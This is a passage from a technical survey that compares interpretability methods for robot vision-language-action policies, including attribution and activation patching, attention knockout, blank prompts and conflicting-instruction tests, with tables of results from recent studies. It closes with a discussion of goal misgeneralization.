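| CorrectNav | 32% | 51% | 56% | 36% |
| AwareVLN | 48% | 42% | 58% | 16% |
| DualVLN | 20% | 41% | 49% | 22% |
| NaVILA | 3% | 34% | 50% | 14% |

In almost half the cases, no deletion changed AwareVLN's route, whereas NaVILA's route almost always changed after at least one deletion. An agent whose route stays the same may still be using its instruction, because it may infer a missing word from the others. A deletion can also change the probabilities of the four moves without changing which one the agent picks.

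To make such recovery harder, Makowski and colleagues also replaced words with their opposites, working from the start of the instruction. For CorrectNav and DualVLN, later decisions stayed stable until the replacements reached later parts of the text, as expected if the agents use each part of the directions when they reach it. NaVILA was sensitive mainly at the start of a route. AwareVLN became unstable near the end regardless of how many words had changed, which the researchers could not explain.

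They found no apparent correlation between sensitivity and success. CorrectNav's individual decisions changed substantially when they blurred its memory, yet its success fell the least in closed loop. AwareVLN's decisions changed less, but its success fell the most. An agent that reacts to a disturbance can correct itself at the next step, and one that hardly reacts at first may still drift off course.

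With only four agents, this is weak evidence that no link exists. The agents predict different numbers of steps at a time, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The closed-loop test also altered remembered images, not instructions. The finding is compatible with the −0.77 correlation Zhang and colleagues reported, because they measured where a policy was sensitive, not how sensitive it was.

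### Activation patching and attribution patching

Interventions on the input show that the goal affects the action but not where in the network this happens. Activation patching can locate the effect. The researcher runs the policy twice on the same observation, once with the original instruction (the clean run) and once with a changed one (the corrupted run). They then repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite the activation at one place, such as the output of one layer, with its value from the clean run. If $M(a)$ is a number computed from the policy's output when that activation has the value $a$, the effect is

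$$\text{activation patching} = M(a_{\text{clean}}) - M(a_{\text{corrupt}})$$

Patching leaves everything computed before the patched place as it was in the corrupted run and can change only what is computed after it. A large effect means that the difference between the two instructions reaches the output through that place.

The method needs a new run for every place tested. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter language model reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching avoids this by using a gradient. Let $\delta = a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupt}}$. A Taylor expansion around the corrupted run gives

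$$M(a_{\text{corrupt}} + \delta) = M(a_{\text{corrupt}}) + \delta^\top \nabla M + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

where the gradient $\nabla M$ and the matrix of second derivatives $H$ are both taken at $a_{\text{corrupt}}$. Subtracting $M(a_{\text{corrupt}})$ from both sides leaves the activation-patching effect on the left. Keeping only the first term on the right gives the estimate:

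$$\text{attribution patching} = \delta^\top \nabla M$$

One backward pass gives the gradient at every place in the network, so two forward passes and one backward pass produce estimates for all of them.

To estimate the effect of changing the goal input, attribution patching multiplies the gradient at the original goal by the difference between the two goals. This is equivalent to integrated gradients with a single step. The estimate can be too small or too large. In the policy $a = \tanh(5g) + 0.1\,s$, changing the goal from $-1$ to 1 changes the action by 2.0, but the estimate is 0.0018 because the gradient at $-1$ is almost zero. Changing the goal from 0 to 1 changes the action by 1.0, but the estimate is 5 because the gradient at 0 is 5.

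### One method, two robot policies

Wulff and Cangelosi tested whether attribution patching works on VLAs by running both methods on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. On their 10,000 recorded LIBERO steps, they changed the instruction in five ways:

- a synonym, such as "cup" for "mug";
- a more general term, such as "drinking vessel" for "mug";
- a reversed direction, such as "right" for "left";
- an object that appears in no LIBERO scene, such as a trombone;
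- an empty instruction.

They patched the output of the attention block in each layer of the part of the model that generates actions. For $M$ they used the training loss, the squared difference between the model's predicted denoising direction and the one that leads to the demonstrated movement. They estimated effects in every layer by attribution patching, then measured them by activation patching in a selection of layers. The correlations between the two were:

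| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The gradient estimates predicted the measured effects very well for GR00T N1.7 but were close to useless for π0.5. The reported p-values imply about 60 comparisons for π0.5, so a 95% interval for its Pearson correlation would run from about −0.2 to 0.3. This interval allows for a weak relationship but excludes one nearly as strong as that for GR00T N1.7.

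Attribution patching and activation patching disagreed most for reversed directions. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 of π0.5, attribution patching estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while activation patching gave effects between about −0.05 and −0.35. The estimates had the wrong sign and were tens to hundreds of times too small in magnitude. For the other four kinds of change, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones.

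Because $M$ is an error, a negative effect in the formula means that restoring the clean activation brought the prediction closer to the demonstration. One would expect this from a layer that carries the direction. Wulff and Cangelosi interpret some negative values in late layers the opposite way, as cases where the altered instruction helped. The two methods disagree under either sign convention.

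The disagreement also weakens some of the study's other findings. The gradient estimates suggested that π0.5 reacts slightly more to changed verbs than to changed nouns, and that GR00T N1.7 does the reverse. Activation patching gives good support for the GR00T N1.7 result, but the gradient method failed on π0.5, so that model's result needs direct patching before anyone relies on it.

Wulff and Cangelosi also measured how much each change altered the layers' representations, using a score for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction had some of the largest effects on the error but hardly changed this arrangement. A small change in the internal state can therefore greatly affect the action, so we can't infer a policy's dependence on its goal from how far its activations move.

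Neither kind of patching shows that the policy used the instruction correctly, because $M$ compares every prediction with the original demonstration. Suppose the demonstrated movement is $+1$ and the experimenter reverses the direction in the instruction. A policy that follows the new instruction moves at $-1$, and one that responds wrongly might move at $+3$. The squared error is 4 for both. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge this and suggest letting the policy act on the changed instruction or comparing its movement with one that suits the new instruction.

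### Curvature and compensation

The most likely cause of these errors is the second-order term in the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, which attribution patching omits. Omitting it can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. For example, suppose $M(a) = a - a^2$ and the patch changes $a$ from 0 to 2. The gradient at 0 is 1, so attribution patching gives $+2$, but the true effect is $2 - 4 = -2$. The second derivative is $-2$, so the omitted term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times (-2) \times 2^2 = -4$, which accounts for the whole error.

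Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured this curvature in language models. They found that it comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and hardly at all from the patched neuron's own activation function. The full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature made them much worse.

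This fits Wulff and Cangelosi's suggestion that nonlinear effects build up across the layers after the patch, and that reversed directions may push π0.5 past a threshold. It doesn't explain why GR00T N1.7 doesn't have the same problem. The models take in the instruction differently. In π0.5, the action positions attend jointly to themselves and to the vision-language model, whereas GR00T N1.7 reads the instruction only in separate layers, one in every four. Because the models also differ in other ways, Wulff and Cangelosi treat any link with architecture as a hypothesis. Measuring the curvature in both models would be a good next step.

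Later layers can also compensate for a change in an earlier one, which language-model researchers call self-repair. Kramár and colleagues explain how this cancellation makes gradient estimates unreliable. When the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small relative error in either one becomes a large relative error in their sum. For example, a component might raise the output by 1.00 directly but cause later layers to lower it by 0.95, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. If it overstates it by 10%, the estimated total is −0.045, which has the wrong sign.

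Wulff and Cangelosi suggest self-repair as a possible reason for the sign changes in late layers, but they didn't test it. This kind of compensation also matters when interpreting activation patching, which measures the net result after later layers have responded. A layer can carry a lot of information about the goal but have almost no patching effect because another layer compensates for the change.

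### Corrected estimators

Kramár and colleagues propose two corrections, which together make up AtP\*. One deals with saturated attention. Suppose an action position attends to two tokens, and the first token's attention score is 5 higher than the second's, giving it a weight of 0.993. If a new instruction makes the score 5 lower instead, the weight falls to 0.007, a change of −0.987, but the gradient estimate of that change is only −0.066. When patching a query or key, AtP\* calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two extra forward runs.

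The other correction deals with cancellation. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which breaks up the cancelling parts, and then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes an extra backward pass for each layer. The correction can find important components that the plain estimate missed, but because taking absolute values discards the sign, it can't settle a disagreement like the one over reversed directions.

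In tests on language models with up to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching needed less computation to find the most important components than the other approximations they tried, and that AtP\* did even better. They tested individual neurons and parts of attention heads. Wulff and Cangelosi patched whole layers, whose effects may be harder to approximate because the changes are larger. AtP\*'s exact attention step would not have helped them directly, because they patched attention outputs rather than queries or keys.

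Another approach averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean activations, which applies integrated gradients to a hidden layer. By completeness, the result approaches the activation-patching effect as the number of points grows. Zhang and Wang instead add the second-order term, either once or in several smaller steps. The table shows their errors for the five attention heads or neurons with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

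| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2, choosing a larger number | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

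Using several steps reduced the error in every case, but a single second-order step more than doubled it on one task, where the patch was too large for the expansion to be accurate. The errors of about 41% on the last task are puzzling, since both multi-step methods should approach the exact effect. Either they need many more steps there, or the reference values include something that the path between the activations leaves out.

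These corrections also require backward passes for each component. The second-order method needs two, and integrated gradients needs one for each point on the component's path. Patching a component directly needs one forward run and gives the exact effect. For a few dozen layers in a robot policy, direct patching is therefore simpler and needs less computation. The corrections would save computation only if one calculation could serve many components at once. Some versions of integrated gradients do this by moving all the activations together, but their estimates are then not guaranteed to converge to each component's own effect.

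Zhang and Wang's method may be more useful for warning that a first-order estimate is unreliable. They divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate and flag ratios above 0.3. In the example $a - a^2$, the ratio is 2. On Pythia-410M, this rule flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Nobody has yet reported the ratio for a robot policy.

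### Reporting agreement

A single correlation between attributions and intervention effects can hide errors in sign and scale. Suppose the attributions for three layers are 1, 2 and 3 and the measured effects are −3, −2 and −1. The Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 1, although every attribution has the wrong sign. Multiplying all the attributions by 100 would not change either correlation.

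Three measures are therefore worth reporting separately. The rank correlation shows whether the gradient method orders the components correctly. Sign agreement is the percentage of components for which the gradient estimate and the measured effect have the same sign. This percentage should exclude effects too small to distinguish from noise, because their signs are arbitrary. The typical ratio of estimate to measured effect shows whether the estimates are the right size.

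Each figure should also be broken down by the type of change to the goal. Suppose replacing a word with a synonym has measured effects of 1, 2 and 3 in three layers, and the method estimates them as 3, 2 and 1. Reversing a direction has effects of 11, 12 and 13, and the method estimates 13, 12 and 11. The method ranks the layers in reverse order for both types of change. Yet the six pairs together have a Pearson correlation of 0.95, about the same as for GR00T N1.7, because reversed directions have larger effects than synonyms. Wulff and Cangelosi partly address this by giving a separate figure without reversed directions. Correlations within each of the five types would show whether the strong result for GR00T N1.7 holds for all of them.

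Gradient estimates can also agree with interventions across components overall but misrank the few that matter most. Zhang and Wang describe an attention head in GPT-2 that ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. A researcher who directly patched only the components with the top 20 estimates would have missed it. To check for such misses, Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of components with low estimates, which puts a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect.

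## Attention compared with blocked pathways and changed instructions

Researchers can check attention weights by blocking a policy's action positions from accessing the instruction, or by changing the instruction and observing where the robot goes. On π0.5, both interventions have given results that one would not predict from the attention weights.

### How attention knockout works

Attention knockout sets chosen attention weights to zero while the policy runs. For a position $i$ that reads from a position $j$, the program adds a number $M_{ij}$ to the attention score before the softmax:

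$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d} + M_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d} + M_{im})}$$

If $M_{ij} = 0$, nothing changes. If $M_{ij} = -\infty$, the weight is zero and position $i$ gets nothing from position $j$ in that head. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, applied the method to robot policies in four steps:

1. Sort the tokens into groups: image, instruction, template and action. Template tokens are the markers and fixed text that surround every instruction.
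2. Choose which group may no longer read which other group.
3. Apply the mask in every layer, or only in a few neighbouring ones to find out where the connection matters.
4. Run the policy in closed loop and compare its success with that of the unmasked policy.

Blocking one source also changes how much attention a position puts on the others, because the remaining weights must add up to 1. Suppose an action position puts 0.2 of its attention on the instruction, 0.7 on the image and 0.1 on other action positions. With the instruction blocked, the other two weights rise to 0.875 and 0.125. A fall in success could come from the missing instruction or from these unfamiliar attention weights.

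The instruction can also reach the action by more than one route. In π0.5, the image and instruction tokens attend to each other, and the action positions attend to both. Blocking the direct route from instruction to action leaves the route through the image tokens open. OpenVLA doesn't have this second route, because its image tokens can't attend to the instruction.

### Blocking the text in π0.5

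Shi and colleagues ran 200 episodes per LIBERO suite for each mask. The table gives π0.5's success rates.

| What the mask blocks | Goal | Long | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Action positions reading the instruction | 97.0% | 86.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Action positions reading the template | 97.5% | 57.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Action positions reading any text | 96.5% | 39.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
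| Image and text reading each other | 11.5% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Both of the previous two | 10.5% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
| Action positions reading the image | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Goal suite is the most informative because the policy needs its instruction there. π0.5 still succeeded 96.5% of the time when its action positions couldn't attend to text. Any goal share computed from those positions' attention to the instruction would be zero, but the instruction still determined which task the robot did.

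The instruction must have reached the action through the image tokens. When Shi and colleagues stopped the image and text tokens from attending to each other but left the direct route open, success on Goal fell to 11.5%, about what Lian and colleagues measured for a model trained without instructions. This mask doesn't isolate the image route perfectly, because it also stops the instruction tokens from attending to the image. But the contrast between 96.5% and 11.5% is hard to explain if the direct route carried most of the goal.

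On the Long suite, blocking all text cut success from 93.5% to 39.0%. Blocking only the instruction reduced it by 7.5 points, while blocking only the template reduced it by 36 points. For π0.5, the template is a marker at the start of the text and a newline at the end, and neither token contains goal information. The drop from blocking all text therefore may not show that the direct route matters for tasks with several steps.

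One possible reason is that some heads put spare attention on these markers, as language models do, and blocking them forces that attention onto other tokens. The markers can also attend to the instruction and image, so they may have picked up content from them. Shi and colleagues didn't test either explanation. In any case, most of the 54.5-point drop isn't evidence that the action positions need to attend to the instruction's own tokens.

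The effects of the masks are not additive. On Long, stopping the image and text from reading each other reduced success to zero, but also blocking the action positions from reading the text raised it to 71.5%. Text processed without the image was probably so different from the action positions' usual input that the model did better when they couldn't read it. If so, the 0% reflects the damage from unusual input more than the importance of the route between image and text.

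The results differed again when only some layers were masked. Blocking the image at the most vulnerable layers reduced success on Long to 4%, whereas blocking the text left success close to normal at every depth. The action positions can presumably get what they need from the text in the layers left unmasked.

### Why OpenVLA's zero is hard to interpret

OpenVLA succeeded 0% of the time on all four suites when its action tokens couldn't read the text. Shi and colleagues conclude that it depends strongly on access to the prompt, which is true, but the prompt contains more than the goal. The mask removed three things at once:

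- the instruction;
- the fixed question around it, which asks what action the robot should take;
- any visual information that the text tokens had gathered from the image.

The last of these is substantial. When Shi and colleagues instead blocked the action tokens from attending to the image, OpenVLA still succeeded in 16% to 44% of episodes on three suites, so it must have received information about the scene through the text tokens.

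Missing goal information is also unlikely to explain a zero success rate on the Object suite, where the scene reveals the task. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty prompt, and it still succeeded in 96% of Object episodes. The comparison isn't exact, because the models differ as well as the interventions.

Shi and colleagues never blocked only the words of OpenVLA's instruction while leaving its template visible. Blocking only the newline lowered performance by 0.4 points on average, and blocking everything except the newline again reduced it to zero. They caution that a knockout shows what a policy needs under that particular intervention, and that the failures it causes may not resemble ordinary ones.

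### Blank prompts

An empty prompt removes the instruction from both routes without changing any attention weights by hand. Grant and colleagues tried this on five VLAs:

| Model | Object, normal | Object, blank | Goal, normal | Goal, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
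| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | not run | not run |

All five models fell to 12% or less on Goal, as expected, but their results on Object ranged from 0% to 96%. Since every model could in principle have inferred the task from the image there, much of this range must reflect how well each one handles missing text.

The trained π0.5 policy relies on language in the Object suite, even though blocking the direct route alone left success at 98.0%. Success was only 31.6% with a blank prompt and 46.0% when Shi and colleagues closed both routes. The task doesn't require the text, since Lian and colleagues' model without instructions almost always succeeded on this suite.

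π0.5 didn't always follow the meaning of the text it relied on. When Grant and colleagues told it not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

### Naming another object in the same scene

Jiang and colleagues changed the goal to another valid one by naming a different object in the instruction. Each LIBERO-Object scene contains six objects that the robot could pick up. They kept the scene fixed and recorded which object the robot tried to pick up. Two of their four policies, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

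| Policy | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |

Real robots behaved in much the same way. π0.5 went for the newly named object in 10.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 4.2%.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 no longer represented the new target. They trained a linear classifier on the average internal state of the instruction tokens, and it identified the newly named object almost perfectly. This is unsurprising, because the average included the positions that hold the object's name. The result shows that the name survived in those positions, but not that the action positions used it.

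For a second measurement, more directly related to the action, Jiang and colleagues applied each policy's output layer to its intermediate states, which gives a rough prediction of the action at every layer and denoising step. Naming another visible object in the instruction changed these predictions more than naming an absent one, and a random sentence changed them most. So the new instruction did affect how the policies generated their actions. But the measurement comes from only one successful run per policy, and it shows how much the predictions changed, but not whether the action moved towards the new object.

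### Attention shares and random sentences

Jiang and colleagues also computed the instruction's share of the value-weighted attention contributions to the action positions. They separately measured how much success fell when a random sentence replaced the instruction. The table shows both measurements, with the drop in success given as a percentage of each policy's normal success rate. RoboTwin 2.0 is a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots.

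| Policy and benchmark | Instruction's share | Success lost with random sentences |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, four LIBERO suites | 25.6–27.9% | 15–88% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin 2.0 | about 1.7% | 33–34% |
| GR00T N1.7, four LIBERO suites | 18.5–23.4% | 37–96% |
| GR00T N1.7, RoboTwin 2.0 | about 12% | 30–38% |

The two measures do not vary together. π0.5's attention share hardly varied across the LIBERO suites, but its loss of success ranged from 15% on Long to 88% on Goal. Its attention share was about fifteen times smaller on RoboTwin than on LIBERO's Spatial and Object suites, while its loss stayed at about a third. GR00T N1.7 had a smaller attention share than π0.5 on LIBERO but a larger loss on every suite.

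A stable share makes sense if the action positions read the instruction in much the same way on every task, even when it is the only clue to the task. The very low share on RoboTwin is harder to explain. RoboTwin policies receive images from three cameras instead of LIBERO's two, but the extra image tokens can't account for a fifteenfold drop. On RoboTwin, the instruction may reach the action mostly through the image tokens, as it does on Goal, but nobody has reported the knockout that would test this.

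A random sentence is a crude way to measure dependence on a goal, because it doesn't state a goal the robot could pursue. Jiang and colleagues also tested replacing just the object nouns, which lowered success much less. π0.5 still succeeded 96.6% of the time on Object and 81.5% on Goal. But the 45-word list used to choose which nouns to replace on LIBERO omits "milk", "ketchup", "soup", "stove" and "wine". An instruction to pick up the milk kept its target, and one to turn on the stove didn't change at all, so the small losses are poor evidence that object names don't matter.

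The better comparison is between the instruction's share of attention and how often the policy goes for the newly named object. The few available figures don't show a consistent relationship. GR00T N1.7's share was higher on LIBERO than on the real robot (at least 18.5% against 13.5%), but it went for the new object less often (1.3% against 4.2%). Jiang and colleagues say their attention results don't establish a cause of the failures.

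### Injected activations

To find out what a policy's internal states contain, Grant and colleagues recorded its activations during one task and used them to replace its activations at every step of another. This extends activation patching to a whole episode.

Blanking π0.5's prompt lowered its success rate to 6% on Goal and 22% on Object. Putting recorded activations into its vision-language part restored much of the loss, raising success to 80% and 70% respectively. This shows that those activations are enough to specify the task even when the prompt doesn't, whereas a knockout tests whether a route is necessary.

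For their best-known result, they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at every action position with activations from a different task, in 1,968 trials. Excluding near ties, π0.5's movements were closer to the injected task than to the task in the prompt 99.6% of the time. A random change of the same size had no such effect. The injected task was the closer match 96.4% of the time for OpenVLA-OFT, but only 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA.

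Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy replays movements tied to fixed positions in space, whatever the scene looks like. But π0.5's action expert has only 18 layers, so overwriting layers 16 and 17 replaces its internal state at or just before the output, leaving the policy little chance to respond to the new scene. The experiment shows that these late activations largely determine the movement, but not that the unmodified policy would ignore the scene.

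Their test on a physical arm shows this distinction. They moved an object 10–15 cm from where it had been during recording. With injected activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. Without them, the same policy moved the arm to the new position.

### Attention follows a moved object, but the arm goes to its old place

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another one in the scene, without injecting anything or changing the instruction, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six VLAs closed at the object's original position in 796 of 800 episodes. π0.5 did so in 121 of 200 episodes and closed on the moved object in 42.

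Attention did not reveal this failure in π0.5. Attention from the tokens of an object's name to the object's new position averaged 6.4 times the mean for the image. When the instruction named something else, the figure was only 1.3, so the object didn't attract attention merely by standing out. In π0, attention from the object's own name was 0.8 times the image mean. From attention alone, one would expect π0.5 to reach for the moved object most of the time.

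π0.5's attention didn't follow every named object, and it showed little preference for the barbecue sauce when that was the one named. Jiang and colleagues happened to use the same object in an example where the named target changes from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce but attention stays on the tomato sauce. Their example may therefore be less typical of π0.5 than it looks.

Zhang and colleagues also consider two reasons a robot might fetch the wrong object. It could be ignoring the instruction and doing the scene's usual task, or it could be using the instruction but going to where the named object stood in training. They chose five scenes in which these explanations predict different movements and asked for an object other than the usual one. With OpenVLA-OFT, the robot went to the location of the scene's usual task in all 100 episodes. With π0.5, it went there in 36 of 200 episodes, and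 in 157 it went to where the requested object had stood in training.

Jiang and colleagues had found that π0.5 usually went for the scene's original object. Some of the difference may come from scenes where that object sits where the newly named object was during training, since the arm would make the same movement whether it was going for the original object or for the remembered place. If so, the instruction controlled more of π0.5's behaviour than their counts suggest, but it did so by directing the arm to a remembered place.

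### Two routes with opposite effects

Zhang and colleagues separately blocked the two routes by which the instruction could affect π0.5's reaching. One mask stopped the image tokens from attending to the instruction, and the other stopped the action positions from doing so. They ran 200 episodes with moved objects for each condition. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where another task's target had stood in training, so they did not count grasps there as reaches.

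| Route blocked | Reached the moved object | Closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Through image tokens | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The route through the image tokens led the arm to the object, while the direct route pulled it back to the old place. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 250 episodes per condition, reaches fell from 35 to 0 with the first mask and rose to 71 with the second.

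Attention from the action positions to the moved object reflected only one of these effects. When the image route was blocked, attention fell to 0.54 times its normal level, in line with the loss of reaches. When the direct route was blocked, the number of reaches more than doubled, but attention barely changed, at 1.04 times its normal level.

The evidence is stronger than in most knockout experiments because Zhang and colleagues verified that each mask blocked only the intended route. When they blocked the image route, reordering the instruction's words did not change the image tokens. The action also stayed the same when they blocked the direct route and altered what the instruction tokens made available to the action positions.

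They also gave the two routes different instructions. In one task, the image tokens received a request for orange juice while the action positions received a request for a second object. The gripper closed where the second object had been in training in 16 of 50 episodes, compared with none when the action positions received the original request or no instruction. This links the pull towards an old place to the content of the instruction, so a general disturbance from the mask is unlikely to explain it.

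The direct route's effect also comes from instruction tokens other than the object's name. Blocking the action positions from attending to just the name tokens left 30 reaches, almost the same number as without a mask. The other instruction tokens can attend to the name and pass its content on. A goal share that counts only the name would therefore miss most of this route's influence.

A single goal share can't represent two opposing effects. Suppose the object's old place is at $-1$ and its new place is at $+1$. The image route adds $+0.3$ to the arm's velocity and the direct route adds $-0.5$, so the arm moves at $-0.2$, towards the old place. The instruction looks weak by the signed total of $-0.2$ but strong by the absolute total of $0.8$. Neither total shows that the arm would move towards the object if the direct route were blocked.

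The same problem affects methods for making a policy follow its instructions. CAG, an existing method, compares the policy's predictions with and without the whole instruction and amplifies the difference. On LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, it barely changed π0.5's success rate (16.4%, compared with 16.6% without it). With CAG, the policy reached the alphabet soup in 5 of 50 trials, down from 21, because CAG also amplified the policy's tendency to move towards the soup's old position.

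Zhang and colleagues instead estimated each route's effect by masking it at every denoising step, then amplified the image route and removed the direct one. The model then reached the moved object in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. They had tuned the method on some of these tasks, but the reach rate also rose from 18.2% to 42.5% on episodes that shared no task or starting state with those used for tuning. The same method barely helped π0, which reached the moved object in only 6 of 500 episodes.

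## What attribution cannot tell when the goal and the scene agree

Robot recordings usually pair each scene with an instruction that suits it, so researchers often measure attributions on inputs where the goal and the scene agree. Even a correctly computed attribution on such inputs may not show what the policy would do if the two called for different actions.

### A policy with two sufficient reasons

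Suppose a robot comes to a junction. Let $g = 1$ if the goal says to turn left and $g = 0$ if it says to go straight on. Let $s = 1$ if the scene suggests turning left, perhaps because the robot always turned left there in training, and $s = 0$ if it suggests going straight on. The policy turns left if either one says left:

$$f = g + s - gs$$

An output of 1 means left and 0 means straight on. At $g = s = 1$ the robot turns left, and the usual measurements give:

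- **Gradients:** $\partial f/\partial g = 1 - s = 0$ and $\partial f/\partial s = 1 - g = 0$.
- **Integrated gradients from zero:** both inputs equal $\alpha$ along the path, so each gets $\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$.
- **Deleting the goal alone:** $f(0,1) = 0 + 1 - 0 = 1$, so the robot still turns left. Deleting the scene alone changes nothing either.
- **Deleting both:** $f(0,0) = 0$, so the robot goes straight on.

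All of these figures are correct. They differ because the two inputs are redundant, meaning that either is enough to produce the turn.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network with the same problem. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input, so it can credit an input whose gradient is zero. Integrated gradients can do this too, but a credit of one half doesn't show what happens when the inputs conflict. Consider a second policy:

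$$\tilde f = g + s - gs - \tfrac{1}{2}(g-s)^2(1-g+s)$$

The extra term and its gradient are zero whenever $g = s$, so the two policies have the same gradients at $g = s = 1$ and the same integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. But at $g = 0$ and $s = 1$ the extra term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 2 = 1$, so the second policy follows the goal and goes straight on. The table adds a third policy, $gs$, which turns left only if both inputs are 1. All the scores are for $g = s = 1$.

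| Policy | Goal's gradient | Goal's integrated gradient | Goal's Shapley value | Told left, scene suggests straight on | Told straight on, scene suggests left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-or, $f$ | 0 | ½ | ½ | Left | Left |
| Goal-following, $\tilde f$ | 0 | ½ | 1 | Left | Straight on |
| Both needed, $gs$ | 1 | ½ | ½ | Straight on | Straight on |

Integrated gradients cannot distinguish any of these policies, because its path passes only through points where goal and scene agree. Shapley values use the conflicting cases but average over them, so the policy for which either input is enough gets the same score as the one that needs both. The actions in the last two columns distinguish all three.

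Deleting the goal tested a conflict here only because zero happened to be a real instruction. A blank prompt shows whether the policy needs an instruction, but not whether it would follow a different one. For example, OpenVLA-OFT's high success on Object with a blank prompt could mean that it ignores its instructions, or that it relies on the scene only when it has no instruction. Zhang and colleagues' test, which requested another object in the same scene, distinguishes between these explanations. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA all still went to the location of the usual task.

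### When training never separates the goal from its substitute

If $g = s$ in every training example, all three policies in the table fit the data perfectly. Goal misgeneralization can arise in the same way.

Using the instruction can reduce the training loss very little even when the scene doesn't fully determine the instruction. *APT* (2026) derives a bound from the inequality that Lian and colleagues used. If the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene is at most $\epsilon$, then the best policy that sees only the scene has a training loss at most $\epsilon$ higher than the best policy that also reads the instruction. For example, if a scene comes with one instruction 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, $\epsilon$ is about 0.056 nats. *APT* argues that training then favours the policy that sees only the scene because it is simpler.

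The bound shows that the incentive is small, but even a small incentive can affect what an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, their agent became much less likely to ignore it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give such rare situations more influence by training agents to minimize worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. This made agents more robust, though some still pursued the wrong goal.

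In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. No one could have predicted this preference from a saliency map made during training, because the line's colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

The experimenters also made gradient maps of the coin agent's value estimate. The maps highlighted the wall at the end of the level at least as much as the coin, so they didn't settle whether the coin had some effect on the estimate. In a direct comparison across 950 images, the coin's presence made no discernible difference to the estimate. But the agent's actions didn't match its value estimate. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.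 The agent had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. Moving right and reaching the wall also coincide in ordinary levels, so separating the coin from the wall was not enough to identify what the agent pursued.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested the robot policy OpenVLA-OFT over 21,350 LIBERO episodes. The policy followed a changed instruction in the Goal suite but ignored it where the layout predicted the task, so a goal share from one suite is a poor guide to behaviour in another. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), policies given an instruction that conflicted with the scene's training task sometimes grasped near the requested object and sometimes near the object from training.

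### The impossibility theorems

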